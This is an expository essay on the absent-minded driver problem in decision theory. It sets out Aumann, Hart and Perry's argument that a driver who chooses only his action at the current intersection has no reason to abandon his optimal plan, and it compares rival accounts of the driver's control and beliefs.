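# Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply to the absent-minded driver paradox

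## The absent-minded driver and the apparent paradox

The absent-minded driver is a problem in decision theory about a person who faces the same choice twice on one journey and cannot tell, either time, whether he has already faced it. The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced it in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), which is about how the standard models of game theory become ambiguous when people forget things. The driver can work out a best plan before he sets off. Once he is on the road, a seemingly sound calculation gives him a reason to abandon the plan, although nothing unexpected has happened and his preferences have not changed.

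The journal *Games and Economic Behavior* published the paper in July 1997, in a special issue on imperfect recall, with a set of replies. In one reply, *The Absent-Minded Driver*, the game theorists Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that there is no paradox, because a driver at an intersection decides only what he does there.

### The story

A man sits in a bar late at night, planning his drive home. The motorway has two exits, and his house lies off the second. If he leaves at the first exit, X, he reaches a disastrous area, which is worth 0 to him. If he leaves at the second, Y, he gets home, which is worth 4. If he drives past both, he cannot turn back and spends the night at a motel at the end of the road, which is worth 1. These payoffs are defined so that, when the ending is uncertain, he wants the highest average payoff, with each ending weighted by its probability.

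The two intersections look the same to the driver, and he knows that when he reaches one he will not remember whether he has already passed the other. Piccione and Rubinstein rule out any outside aid to memory, such as a note on the dashboard. They suggest that a reader who finds the story far-fetched should think of the seventeenth exit on a long road, where losing count is easy.

Game theorists draw such a problem as a decision tree. Each point at which the driver must act is a node, each action is a branch leading away from it, and each final branch ends in a payoff. Nodes that the decision maker cannot tell apart are grouped into an information set. X and Y form a single information set because the driver knows when he is at an intersection but not which one it is. A strategy must assign the same behaviour to every node in an information set, so he cannot follow the plan "continue at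 X, leave at Y", which would bring him home for certain.

Piccione and Rubinstein define a person's experience at a decision point as the sequence of information sets he has passed through, including the present one, and the actions he took along the way. He has perfect recall if all the points in any one information set share the same experience. The driver lacks perfect recall because X and Y are in the same information set but his experience at each is different. At X it consists of one intersection, and at Y it consists of an intersection, a decision to continue, and another intersection.

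The driver confuses two decision points on the same path through the game tree, and he may pass through both in one night. When a card player forgets a card she saw or a move she made earlier in the hand, which is a more familiar failure of recall, the points she confuses lie on different paths, so only one of them can occur in any given play. Piccione and Rubinstein used the term absent-mindedness for the driver's problem, which is being unable to tell at a decision point whether one has already passed through an identical one on the same trip. A person who always knows how many moves have gone before cannot be absent-minded, as *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* (2026) notes, because the count alone would distinguish the two points.

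The condition can arise without a literal lapse of memory. Wittbrodt (2025), in *Bargaining with Absentmindedness*, gives the example of a negotiating committee whose mandate specifies which offers it may accept, regardless of how many rounds remain. Its members may know the date and still have to apply the same rule in every round.

### The best plan

Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise. He can either plan to exit at any intersection he comes to, which takes him off the road at X for a payoff of 0, or plan always to continue, which takes him to the motel for a payoff of 1. His best plan is always to continue, even though it means he will not get home.

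He can do better by tossing a coin at every intersection, which gives him some chance of continuing at X and leaving at Y. With a fair coin his expected payoff is 1.25. Game theorists call this a behavioural strategy. In a mixed strategy, he would toss the coin once, in the bar, and follow the result all night. That toss only chooses between the two strategies just described, which pay 0 and 1, so his expected payoff cannot exceed 1. For people with perfect recall, the two ways of randomising lead to the same distributions over outcomes, but for the driver they do not. Harold Kuhn proved the result for perfect recall in 1953, and Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026) start from it in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*.

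Let p be the probability that he continues, which is the same at every visit because he cannot tell the visits apart. The possible trips are as follows.

| Trip | Payoff | Probability | Probability when p = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves at X | 0 | 1 − p | 1/3 |
| Continues at X, leaves at Y | 4 | p(1 − p) | 2/9 |
| Continues at both | 1 | p² | 4/9 |

His expected payoff before the trip is

U(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p².

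The slope of this curve is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where U(p) = 4/3. So 2/3 is the planning-optimal probability, the one that maximises expected payoff as judged before the trip. Even under this plan, the probability that he gets home is only 2/9.

The expected payoff has a squared term because the driver can pass through the same information set twice in one trip, using p each time. The payoff is therefore a curve in p, and it peaks strictly between always leaving and always continuing. If no trip can pass through an information set twice, the expected payoff is a straight-line function of the probabilities used at that set. A straight line is never higher in the middle than at both ends, so some strategy without randomising is at least as good as any with it, as the mathematician John Isbell showed in 1957.

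### Second thoughts at an intersection

The paradox first appears in the version without randomising. The driver plans to continue, sets off, and comes to an intersection. Under his plan he passes both X and Y every night, so it seems reasonable to give each a probability of 1/2. If he leaves now, he gets 0 if this is X and 4 if it is Y, for an expected payoff of 2. Continuing as planned gives him 1, so he seems to have a reason to leave.

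If he is disposed to reason like this, he does so at X, the first intersection he meets, and gets a payoff of 0. He may realize that he must be at X, because he would have reasoned the same way at any earlier intersection and exited there. But at X he should continue, and if he would always conclude that, he is back to giving each intersection probability 1/2. Piccione and Rubinstein remark that the reasoning becomes circular.

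One might suspect that the trouble comes from forbidding the driver his coin. It does not, though showing this takes more care over what he believes when he arrives at an intersection. Imagine 900 trips with p = 2/3. He reaches X on all 900 and goes on to Y on 600. Of the 1,500 occasions on which he finds himself at an intersection, 900 are at X, a share of 0.6. In general N trips produce N visits to X and, on average, pN visits to Y, so the probability of being at X is

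a = N / (N + pN) = 1 / (1 + p).

This is the visit-frequency belief. It resembles Bayes' rule, the usual formula for revising a probability given new evidence, but its denominator, 1 + p, is the expected number of visits per trip and can exceed one. Piccione and Rubinstein adopted this belief but granted that another way of forming it was also reasonable.

In *The Forgetful Passenger*, a short companion to their reply, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) argue for counting visits. A car leaves the road with probability 1/2 at each intersection, and its passenger has no control over it and is as forgetful as the driver. Before the start, the passenger's probability that the car will pass both intersections is 1/4. At an intersection, the visit-frequency belief is 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y. The chance of passing both is 1/4 from X and 1/2 from Y, so the overall probability is 1/3. Suppose the passenger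 is offered a $30 ticket that pays $100 if the car passes both. With these probabilities, the ticket loses $5 on average if bought before the start and gains about $3.33 if bought at an intersection.

A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection makes an average profit of $5 a trip. Half of all trips end with one losing ticket, a quarter with two losing tickets, and a quarter with two winning tickets. The passenger would break even at a price of $33.33 a ticket, which is also the price that someone with the 2/3 and 1/3 belief would consider fair. The visit-frequency belief therefore gives the correct price for bets repeated at every visit.

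The driver can now review his plan. He set out with p = 2/3, so he gives X a probability of a = 0.6, and he asks which p would be best from here on. If he is at X, the whole trip lies ahead of him and p is worth p² + 4p(1 − p). If he is at Y, one choice remains, and p is worth p + 4(1 − p). His expected payoff is

a[p² + 4p(1 − p)] + (1 − a)[p + 4(1 − p)].

With a held fixed, the slope of this expression in p is 7a − 3 − 6ap, and the best p is (7a − 3)/(6a), or zero where that is negative. At a = 0.6, the driver now seems to do best by continuing with probability 1/3, half the 2/3 he planned. By this calculation, switching raises his expected payoff from 1.6 to 1.8. The formula gives 2/3 only when a = 1, which means the driver is certain he is at the first intersection. Piccione and Rubinstein find that belief unreasonable in someone who often drives past it.

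As in the simpler version, following the advice lowers the driver's expected payoff. If he continues with probability 1/3 at every intersection, he averages U(1/3) = 1, which is no more than he could get without a coin. The advice also changes once he adopts 1/3, because his belief about where he is depends on his plan. A driver who had set out with p = 1/3 would give X a probability of 3/4, and the same formula would then give 1/2. The formula returns the probability he started with only at 4/9. Before the trip, that plan has an expected payoff of 32/27, about 1.19, compared with 4/3 for his original plan.

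### Two principles in conflict

Piccione and Rubinstein trace the puzzle to a clash between two principles, each of which seems a minimal requirement of rationality. One is that a person who has chosen the best plan need not re-examine it while carrying it out, unless his information or tastes have changed. The other is that a person should always maximise his expected payoff given his current beliefs. The driver keeps to p = 2/3 under the first principle, or to "always continue" if he cannot randomise, but should revise his plan under the second.

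People often depart from their own plans, usually because their tastes have changed or they have learned something new. Someone who resolves in the morning to skip dessert may want it by the evening, and someone may turn back on hearing that a bridge is closed. Neither explanation fits the driver. He ranks home, motel and disaster as he did in the bar, and all that has happened since is that he has come to an intersection, as he was certain he would. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* similarly describes him as re-evaluating his strategy because his circumstances have changed, though he expected the change all along.

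His beliefs do change, however, and this changes the value he puts on the trip even if he keeps the same plan. The plan is worth 4/3 in the bar and 1.6 at an intersection. Adam Grove and Joseph Halpern, in another of the 1997 replies, pointed out that he would consider 4/3 a fair price for giving up the trip beforehand but would refuse it once under way. The passenger's lottery tickets show that such a change can be harmless. But the passenger has no say in the route, and Aumann and colleagues say explicitly that their example is not about the driver's problem, which is whether his plan for the intersections is still best when he reaches one.

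In their closing response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein maintained that the example has its full force when the driver cannot randomise, because a theory of rational choice must handle whatever options a person has, and those may not include tossing a coin. They had already written that committing to the best plan is "obviously the normative rule of behavior". But they could not settle how a driver who maximises his expected payoff at the intersection could be brought to agree, and after reading all the replies they said they were still confused about it.

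## The reply: the driver chooses only where he is

Aumann, Hart and Perry object that the driver assumes more control than he has when he reconsiders his plan. When he compares values of p on the road, he acts as if he were choosing a single value for the rest of the night. But he can make only the decision in front of him, and he will make any later decision when he gets to it.

Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply rests on two observations, which Piccione and Rubinstein quote in their closing response. The first is that a driver at an intersection "can determine the action only there", because he is not at the other one. The second is that he must reason the same way at both intersections, and he knows this.

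The driver chooses separately at each intersection, but he can be sure that he reaches the same conclusion at both. Neither choice causes the other, just as two calculators given the same sum show the same answer without either affecting the other. So he first works out his best choice at the intersection where he is, taking his behaviour at the other as fixed. He then asks which choices are still best if he behaves the same way at both.

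### The choice at one intersection

Let p be the probability that the driver continues at his current intersection and q the probability that he continues at the other one. He reaches Y only if he continued at X, so by the visit-frequency belief he is at X with probability 1/(1 + q) and at Y with probability q/(1 + q). These probabilities depend only on q, because his current choice cannot affect how he got there.

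If he is at X, leaving pays 0. Continuing takes him to Y, where he leaves with probability 1 − q for a payoff of 4 and otherwise gets 1. His choice of p at X is therefore worth p[4(1 − q) + q], or p(4 − 3q). If he is at Y, p is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

[p(4 − 3q) + q(4 − 3p)] / (1 + q) = [4q + p(4 − 6q)] / (1 + q).

*The Absentminded Driver* (Schwarz 2008), a draft that rejects the reply's solution, attributes the same formula to Aumann and colleagues. With q fixed, the payoff is linear in p, with slope (4 − 6q)/(1 + q). The driver should continue for certain if q is below 2/3 and leave for certain if q is above 2/3. If q is exactly 2/3, the slope is zero and every p gives the same payoff.

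| q at the other intersection | Probability of being at X | Payoff from leaving here | Payoff from continuing here | Best choice here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 | Continue |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | 1 | 5/2 | Continue |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2 | Continue |
| 2/3 | 3/5 | 8/5 | 8/5 | Either |
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | Leave |

The reply also requires p to equal q. If q is below 2/3, the best p is 1, and if q is above 2/3, the best p is 0, so the best p can equal q only when both are 2/3. Aumann and colleagues call a probability action-optimal if it is a best choice at the present intersection when the driver uses the same probability at the other. In this problem, 2/3 is the only action-optimal probability, and it is also the plan he made in the bar.

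Piccione and Rubinstein had done the same check at 2/3 in their original paper. The driver believes he is at X with probability 0.6. Leaving gives him 4 if he is at Y and 0 if he is at X, so its expected payoff is 0.4 × 4 = 8/5. Continuing is worth 2 on average if he is at X and 1 if he is at Y, so its expected payoff is also 8/5.

The tempting calculation gave the driver 1.8 instead of 1.6 for switching his probability of continuing from 2/3 to 1/3, but only because it assumed that a driver at X who switches now also switches at Y. Suppose instead that he switches only at this intersection. If he is at X, he gets 2/3 on average, because he continues with probability 1/3 and the road beyond is worth 2 to him. If he is at Y, he gets 3 on average. His expected payoff is therefore 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 3 = 1.6, the same as if he had not switched.

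Once the driver knows that q is 2/3, he is indifferent between his choices. He should be just as indifferent at the other intersection, and Schwarz asks how he can then be certain that he uses 2/3 there. Aumann and colleagues answer that his two choices need coordinating and that, in a phrase Piccione and Rubinstein quote, "coordination can take place only before he starts out". The driver knows q because he remembers his plan, or can work it out again. So the reply shows only that a driver who has the plan gains nothing by dropping it, not that a driver without one would arrive at 2/3 by reasoning on the road. That seems enough to meet the original puzzle, which was about a driver with a reason to abandon his plan.

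### Why the best plan always passes the test

The agreement between plan and action does not depend on the payoffs 0, 4 and 1. Take any problem with a single information set and two actions, continue and leave, and number its decision points from 1 to n. Suppose the driver could use a different probability at each point, p₁ at the first, p₂ at the second and so on, and let W(p₁, …, pₙ) be his expected payoff.

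No trip passes through the same point twice, so W is a straight-line function of each probability taken separately. Its slope in pᵢ is rᵢgᵢ. Here rᵢ is the probability of reaching point i, and gᵢ is the amount by which continuing there beats leaving there, given what he does afterwards. The real driver must use the same p everywhere, so U(p) = W(p, …, p). By the chain rule, the slope of U is the sum of the separate slopes:

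U′(p) = r₁g₁ + … + rₙgₙ.

On the road, the driver does not know which point he has reached. Let N = r₁ + … + rₙ be the expected number of visits per trip. The visit-frequency belief gives point i the probability rᵢ/N, so his expected gain from continuing instead of leaving, at this one visit, is

G = (r₁g₁ + … + rₙgₙ) / N.

The two sums are equal, so U′(p) = N × G. In the driver's case, r₁ = 1, r₂ = p, g₁ = 4 − 3p and g₂ = −3. N is then 1 + p, and the sum is 4 − 6p, which is the slope of U found earlier.

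Any planning-optimal p is also action-optimal. If p lies strictly between 0 and 1, the curve is flat there, so G is zero and the driver is indifferent at each visit. If the best plan is always to continue, the curve cannot be falling at p = 1, so G is zero or positive and continuing is a best choice. If the best plan is always to leave, G is zero or negative and leaving is a best choice.

One can see why this works by changing p by a small amount e at both intersections. The driver's payoff changes by

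e(4 − 3p) − 3pe − 3e².

The first term is the effect of a change at X alone, the second is the effect of a change at Y alone, and the third appears only when he changes both. A driver who considers one visit at a time misses only the third term, which is negligible for small changes. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, prove a version for any number of actions and information sets, and interpret it in much this way. The effect of a deviation at one visit, multiplied by the expected number of visits, gives the main effect of a small change made at every visit.

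The theorem also holds if there is a motel at the first exit too, so that leaving at X pays 1. Schwarz suggests that no probability would then satisfy the reply's conditions, but q = 1/2 does, because the slope in p, (3 − 6q)/(1 + q), is zero there. The payoff before the trip, 1 + 3p − 3p², also peaks at p = 1/2.

A choice can be action-optimal without being planning-optimal, so the converse of the theorem is false. This can happen when a person would gain only by changing what he does at two visits, because changing it at one visit then doesn't help. Tewolde and colleagues give a game in which a strategy worth 0 is action-optimal for this reason, although the best strategy is worth 5/4.

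### Why the trip is worth more on the road

The reply still leaves a difference between the bar and the road. The plan is worth 4/3 before the trip and 8/5 at an intersection. Both figures are correct because they are averages over different things.

Take the 900 trips with p = 2/3 again. On average, 300 end in the disastrous area, 200 at home and 400 at the motel, for a total payoff of 200 × 4 + 400 × 1 = 1,200, or 4/3 a trip. Now suppose the driver writes down the payoff of his current trip each of the 1,500 times he is at an intersection. He writes down each nonzero payoff twice, because those trips pass through both intersections, and each zero once. The entries add up to 2,400, and their average is 8/5. This is higher than 4/3 because the trip's expected payoff is 4/3 when he is at X but 2 when he is at Y, where he can no longer end up in the disastrous area.

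None of this gives him a reason to change his plan, since at q = 2/3 the trip is worth 8/5 whatever he does at this intersection. He would go wrong only if he tried to maximize the average over visits. Schwarz calculates that, with the same p at both intersections, this average is highest at about p = 0.53. A driver who used that probability would average about 1.28 a trip, less than the 4/3 his plan gives.

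The passenger in *The Forgetful Passenger* is in a similar position. For him, the $30 ticket is a bad buy at the start and a good one on the road. Aumann and colleagues explain that being at the start is like knowing that one is at X. The ticket is worth only $25 there, but $50 at Y. The passenger cannot tell X from Y, so he must buy at both or at neither. Buying at both loses him $5 at X on every trip and gains him $20 at Y on half of them, so it is the best plan. Buying is also the better choice at any single visit, whatever he does at the other intersection. He therefore never has a reason to depart from his plan, even though he values the ticket differently at the start and on the road.

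The same note has a second example, in which the passenger forgets things but never passes through the same information set twice. His probability of reaching the winning destination is 1/3 at the start and is certain to become 1/2 later, so the fair price of a ticket that pays $100 there rises from $33.33 to $50. Forgetting can therefore produce such a shift even without absent-mindedness.

Grove and Halpern observed that the driver would turn down 4/3 on the road although he thought it a fair price in the bar, which is the same change in value. He loses nothing on average by turning down exactly 4/3, but he can lose by turning down a higher offer. Suppose that at every intersection someone offers him 1.5 to end the trip there. If he plans to refuse, he values the trip at 1.6 and keeps refusing, and he averages 4/3. If he always accepted, he would get 1.5. Always accepting also passes the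 one-visit test, because he would then know he was at X, and by refusing he could at best collect the 1.5 at the next intersection. So both policies are action-optimal, and he needs the calculation from the bar to see that accepting is better.

### A driver without a coin

The proof depends on small changes in p, which a driver who cannot randomise cannot make. He must use p = 0 or p = 1, and the first and last rows of the table show that neither is action-optimal. If he always continues at the other intersection, he does better to leave here, and if he always leaves there, he does better to continue here. His best plan is still always to continue, even though it is not action-optimal.

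Piccione and Rubinstein report that Aumann and colleagues found this case not particularly interesting and assumed they would agree. Piccione and Rubinstein disagreed, because they think the paradox is strongest here. Schwarz sides with them and adds that the reply doesn't help a driver who lacks a coin with the right bias. If a driver can toss one fair coin at each intersection, or simply continue or leave, his best plan is to toss the coin, which is worth 5/4. But given that he tosses it at the other intersection, tossing it at this one is worth 5/3 and continuing for certain is worth 2, so he again has a reason to depart from his plan.

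Later work on causal decision theory has a related limitation. The theory judges an act by what it would bring about, and so supports holding the other visits fixed. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) let their agents randomise partly because their version of the theory does not work well otherwise, even in much simpler problems.

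Piccione and Rubinstein seem to have the stronger argument here. A driver without a coin who accepts both of the reply's observations still has no choice that he can both make and endorse. The reply's method has no solution to this case, though the case is rarer in practice because most people can find something random to act on, such as the last digit on a clock.

### Where the idea came from

The paper that introduced the driver, by Piccione and Rubinstein, had already defined the reply's approach of holding one's behaviour at other visits fixed. They start from the economist Robert Strotz's 1956 treatment of people whose tastes change over time, which models such a person as a series of selves, each in charge of its own decisions. Normally there is one self for each information set. The driver would then have a single self, who sets the probability for both intersections, and his only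 consistent choice would be to continue with probability 4/9. In what Piccione and Rubinstein call the modified multiselves approach, each visit has its own self, who assumes that a "twin-self" will keep to the original strategy whatever he does now.

They prove in Proposition 3 that every optimal strategy is consistent in this modified sense, for any number of information sets. If one action at some information set did better, at a single visit, than an action the strategy uses, then moving a little probability from the worse action to the better one would raise the expected payoff calculated before the trip, so the strategy would not be optimal. They add that the result for the driver depends on the visit-frequency belief and fails with the other belief they thought reasonable.

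Piccione and Rubinstein also say that discussions with Aumann and the game theorist Roger Myerson were very helpful in shaping this part of their paper, but they don't say who contributed what. Later papers credit the mathematics to Piccione and Rubinstein. Cooper and colleagues credit them with showing that the best plan is compatible with one-visit reasoning. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, cite them, along with more recent work, for the link between one-visit deviations and the slope of the payoff.

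Aumann and colleagues added the claim that this is the correct way to understand the driver's position. They wrote in their abstract that once one adopts it, "there is no paradox or inconsistency". In an early version of the abstract, they called Piccione and Rubinstein's analysis "unsound", but they softened this to "questionable" in a December 1996 revision. They accepted that one can imagine situations in which their two observations fail, but said that Piccione and Rubinstein had yet to describe an explicit one that produced a paradox.

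Piccione and Rubinstein compared this to demanding an explicit example of a barber who shaves all and only those who do not shave themselves. They said that a scenario required to rest on assumptions that guarantee consistent behaviour could not, by definition, contain a paradox. In their original paper, they found some intuitive appeal both in holding the driver's choices at other visits fixed and in letting one decision govern every visit, but judged neither "to be universally valid". After reading the reply, they called its assumptions possible and even plausible, but saw no compelling reason to treat them as the only way to understand the problem.

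## Rival accounts of what the driver controls and believes

Other writers on the driver start from different assumptions about which visits his present choice controls and what he should believe about his location, and some reach different answers. The main alternative to the visit-frequency belief is the per-trip belief, which keeps each trip's prior probability and divides it equally among that trip's visits.

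| What the present choice governs | Belief about location | Resulting p | Average payoff per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| This visit only | Visit-frequency | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| This visit only | Per-trip | about 0.74 | 1.32 |
| This visit and any later one | Visit-frequency, based on his old p | 4/9 | 1.19 |
| This visit and any later one | Certainty of being at X | 2/3 | 1.33 |
| Every visit | Visit-frequency, based on his new p | about 0.53 | 1.28 |
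| Every visit | Per-trip, based on his new p | 2/3 | 1.33 |

### Control over the next intersection

The tempting calculation on the road assumes that the p the driver picks now will also apply at any later intersection. On this assumption a plan is stable only if the formula p = (7a − 3)/(6a), where a is his probability of being at X, returns the p he started with. Multiplying the formula by 6 and replacing 1/a with 1 + p gives

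6p = 7 − 3(1 + p) = 4 − 3p,

so the only stable plan is p = 4/9.

Aumann, Hart and Perry dismiss the driver's control over his action at the other intersection as a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein reply that it is just as mysterious for a driver to regard a change of action as a one-off, with no bearing on what he will do later in identical circumstances.

Aumann and colleagues can grant that the driver's present choice is evidence about his other choices without granting that he controls them, since their own second observation is that he reasons the same way at both intersections. But if a change of action is evidence about what he will do later, it is equally evidence about what he did earlier, because the circumstances were identical then. The calculation behind 4/9 instead applies the new p to the road ahead and the old p to the road behind. So the oddity that Piccione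 and Rubinstein point out does not support 4/9 in particular.

A defender of 4/9 might say that the driver can commit himself to later actions but cannot change earlier ones. But Halpern and Pass (2016), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, repeat Halpern's earlier point that if a player can change strategy and always knows which strategy he is using, his information sets no longer describe what he knows. A driver who set out with 2/3, switched to 1/3 at X and remembered the switch would realise at Y that he had already passed an intersection. The defender therefore needs a commitment that fixes the driver's later actions without reminding him that he made it.

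Piccione and Rubinstein describe a computer program that works out the rational p and runs at every intersection. Each time, the driver types Y to accept its output, or N to replace it with a program that continues with some other probability, p*, from then on. They think a rational driver should type Y whatever p* is. But suppose the output is 2/3, p* is 1/3, and the driver believes he typed Y at any earlier intersection. Typing N is then worth 1.8 to him and typing Y only 1.6. The only output for which no p* makes typing N better is 4/9. They add that one can easily devise a different test that 4/9 fails.

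The example does give the driver control over the next intersection, but it also changes the problem he faces in the bar. Suppose he plans to type N with probability r whenever the program asks. With an output of 2/3 and p* = 1/3, his expected payoff before the trip is

4/3 + r/3 − 2r²/3.

His expected payoff peaks at 11/8 when r, the probability that he types N, is 1/4. That is slightly more than the 4/3 he gets by always typing Y. Typing N helps because the new program does not ask again, so what he does at intersection Y can depend on what he typed at X. The intuition that he should always type Y is therefore wrong even when he is planning in the bar. Since the best plan always passes the one-visit test, a driver who plans to type N a quarter of the time has no reason to change that plan on the road.

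### Two agents instead of one driver

Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, reaches 2/3 by reformulating the problem. Gilboa argues that a properly formulated decision problem never has an information set that a single path crosses twice, and that the paradox comes from breaking this rule. Gilboa therefore replaces the driver with two agents who have the same payoffs. One of them, chosen with equal probability, acts at X, and the other acts at Y if the car gets that far. Each agent acts at most once, without knowing who went first.

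The visit-frequency belief now follows from ordinary Bayes' rule. If the other agent continues with probability q, an agent acts at X with probability 1/2 and at Y with probability q/2, so when his turn comes he believes he is at X with probability 1/(1 + q). His choice is then the same as the driver's in Aumann, Hart and Perry's reply, and continuing with probability 2/3 is the only equilibrium in which both agents behave alike.

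Lipman (1997), in *More Absentmindedness*, regards the two arguments as essentially the same, but thinks Gilboa's version gives a very clear answer to Grove and Halpern's puzzle about why the trip is worth more on the road. In that version, an agent who has to act learns that the other agent did not already leave at X. When both agents continue with probability 2/3, each sits out one trip in six because the other acted first and left at X, and those trips pay 0. The other five-sixths pay 8/5 on average. The average over all trips is therefore 5/6 × 8/5 = 4/3, and the rise to 8/5 is an ordinary response to information.

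The game also has an equilibrium that the driver cannot reach. If one agent always leaves and the other always continues, the car gets home when the agent who continues acts first, and otherwise it leaves at X. The average payoff is 2, and neither agent can gain by changing. The driver cannot divide the roles like this because he cannot tell which agent he is. *Inducing Absent-Mindedness in the Lab* (Deck and Sarangi, 2006) describes an experiment by Huck and Müller (2002) on Gilboa's game in which fixed pairs of players came to divide the roles, with one leaving and the other continuing. Players who met a random partner each time came close to the randomised equilibrium.

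Piccione and Rubinstein doubt that anyone would think about the drive home as a game between two selves, each equally likely to go first. They also object that, by definition, the selves in this game cannot control each other's actions, so Gilboa's description rules out the disputed possibility instead of arguing against it. This is a fair objection to Gilboa's claim that the problem should be formulated this way. But the game still shows that the visit-frequency belief doesn't need a special rule for forgetful people.

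### Replanning within limits

Two other replies from 1997 allow some replanning and also arrive at 2/3. According to Piccione and Rubinstein's summary, Battigalli lets a decision maker change his current action and his plans for information sets that the original strategy would never reach. The reasoning is that he cannot send new orders to a later self who is already due to act on the old ones. The driver has only one information set and is certain to reach it, so he can change only his current action. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that someone may be able to send orders even when he cannot send information. For example, an officer who cannot describe the enemy's position to the artillery may still be able to tell it to fire.

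Halpern lets the driver revise his whole plan, but only at the first intersection. The driver therefore believes he is at X when he reviews it, which makes continuing with probability 2/3 the best choice again. Piccione and Rubinstein find this belief hard to justify. Perhaps a driver who wants to change his plan can infer that he is at X, because he would have changed it at the first opportunity. But a driver who is content with his plan has no grounds for ruling out Y. Halpern and Pass later defined an equilibrium for players who choose a strategy before the game and commit to it. They acknowledge that this differs from the usual idea, in which players reconsider at each information set.

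Lipman rejects the assumption that there is one true way to model how a forgetful person sees his situation, and Piccione and Rubinstein fully agree. Some later game theorists have still preferred one-visit control. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) point out that when people have perfect recall, considering only one deviation at a time doesn't change the outcome. Since the restriction also removes the paradox in the driver's case, there is good reason to adopt it as a general convention, though this doesn't prove that the driver must think this way.

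### The per-trip belief

With the per-trip belief, one-visit control no longer leads to p = 2/3. Of 900 trips with p = 2/3, on average 300 include one visit and 600 include two. The per-trip belief assigns probability 1/3 to being at X on a one-visit trip and splits the other 2/3 equally between X and Y. The total probability of being at X is therefore 2/3, compared with 0.6 under the visit-frequency belief. For any p, the per-trip probability of being at X is 1 − p/2.

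Suppose the driver has this belief and takes as fixed that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other intersection. Continuing is worth 2 at X and 1 at Y, for an expected payoff of 5/3. Leaving is worth 0 at X and 4 at Y, for an expected payoff of 4/3. He strictly prefers to continue, so his best plan fails the one-visit test. Leaving and continuing are equally good only when p is about 0.74. Schwarz finds the same cut-off but concludes that no probability passes the test, because in Schwarz's formula randomizing at the cut-off is worse than leaving or continuing for certain.

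Schwarz still defends the per-trip belief, which corresponds to a position in the Sleeping Beauty problem. There, experimenters wake a sleeper once or twice depending on a fair coin toss, and she cannot remember any earlier waking. "Halfers" think she should still give each result a probability of 1/2 when she wakes. "Thirders" count wakings and give a probability of 1/3 to the result that leads to one waking.

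A halfer driver faces no paradox if he judges whole policies, assuming the same p at every intersection. When he arrives at an intersection, the probabilities of the three trips are still 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p². His expected payoff is therefore still 4p − 3p², which reaches its maximum of 4/3 at p = 2/3, as it did in the bar.

This has a drawback, which Schwarz builds into the calculation. Suppose p is 2/3 and someone tells the halfer driver that he is at X. Once he rules out Y, he assigns equal probabilities to leaving at X and to continuing. He must therefore think that a coin he has not yet tossed is equally likely to land either way, even though he knows it favours continuing by two to one.

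In their original paper, Piccione and Rubinstein raised a different objection, based on betting. Suppose the driver is equally likely to start on a road with one intersection or a road with two, and he always continues. At each intersection someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if he is on the shorter road and costs him $1 if he is on the longer one. The bet is worth 5 cents by the per-trip belief. But he accepts it twice on the longer road, so he wins $1.10 on half his trips and loses $2 on the other half, an average loss of 45 cents.

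A halfer can avoid this loss by judging bets as Schwarz's driver judges exits. The policy of accepting at every intersection has an expected value of minus 45 cents both before the trip and on the road, so he turns the bet down. The objection therefore applies only to someone who holds the per-trip belief and considers each visit separately. In these examples, the visit-frequency belief gives good results when the driver decides one visit at a time, and the per-trip belief does when he chooses a policy for the whole trip.

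### A belief that changes with the policy

The visit-frequency belief can also be combined with control over every visit. Evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what one should expect on learning that one does it, would treat a driver who counts visits this way. Schwarz (2015), in *Lost memories and useless coins*, argues that the analysis of the driver depends both on whether one is a halfer or a thirder and on whether one uses evidential or causal decision theory.

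Milano and Perea (2024), in *Rational updating at the crossroads*, reach this combination without relying on evidential decision theory. They describe the driver's situation with centred possibilities, each of which specifies a whole trip and a time within it. Three trips and two times make six possibilities, and the two times are equally likely within each trip. When the driver sees an intersection, he learns that he has not already left at X, which rules out one of the six. Bayes' rule then gives X the probability 1/(1 + p), and his expected payoff is

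(8p − 6p²)/(1 + p).

This is highest at p = √(7/3) − 1, or about 0.53. Milano and Perea accept that 2/3 is best before the trip, but regard the change to 0.53 as a proper response to what the driver has learned. But new information alone cannot justify the change, because Gilboa's agent also learns that the car has not left the road before his turn, and 2/3 remains an equilibrium for him.

Milano and Perea also argue that only their solution protects the driver from a set of bets that loses money however the trip ends. Suppose a halfer driver with p = 2/3 makes a bet before he starts. He wins $1.90 if he ends up at home or at the motel, and loses $2.20 if he ends up in the disastrous area. At each intersection he can make a second bet, which costs him $1 if he ends up at home or at the motel and pays $2.10 if he ends up in the disastrous area. He gives the disastrous area a probability of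 1/3 throughout, so each bet looks favourable. But he makes the second bet twice whenever he passes X, and he loses 10 cents wherever he ends up.

Their theorem shows that the driver avoids all such pairs of bets exactly when his probability of reaching home or the motel, judged on the road, is 2p/(1 + p). He can meet this condition at any p strictly between 0 and 1 by holding the matching belief. A driver who keeps to 2/3 and believes he has a 4/5 chance of reaching home or the motel is as safe from these bets as one who switches to 0.53. So the theorem supports the visit-frequency belief over the per-trip belief, at least for bets considered one at a time, but it gives no reason to prefer 0.53 to 2/3.

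The proof also depends on the driver controlling only his decision at the current visit. Milano and Perea value each roadside bet separately because the driver has "no immediate control over his betting decision at the other time period". Yet when they calculate the best p, they let one choice determine his behaviour at both intersections. If they treated exits as they treat bets, they would get 2/3.

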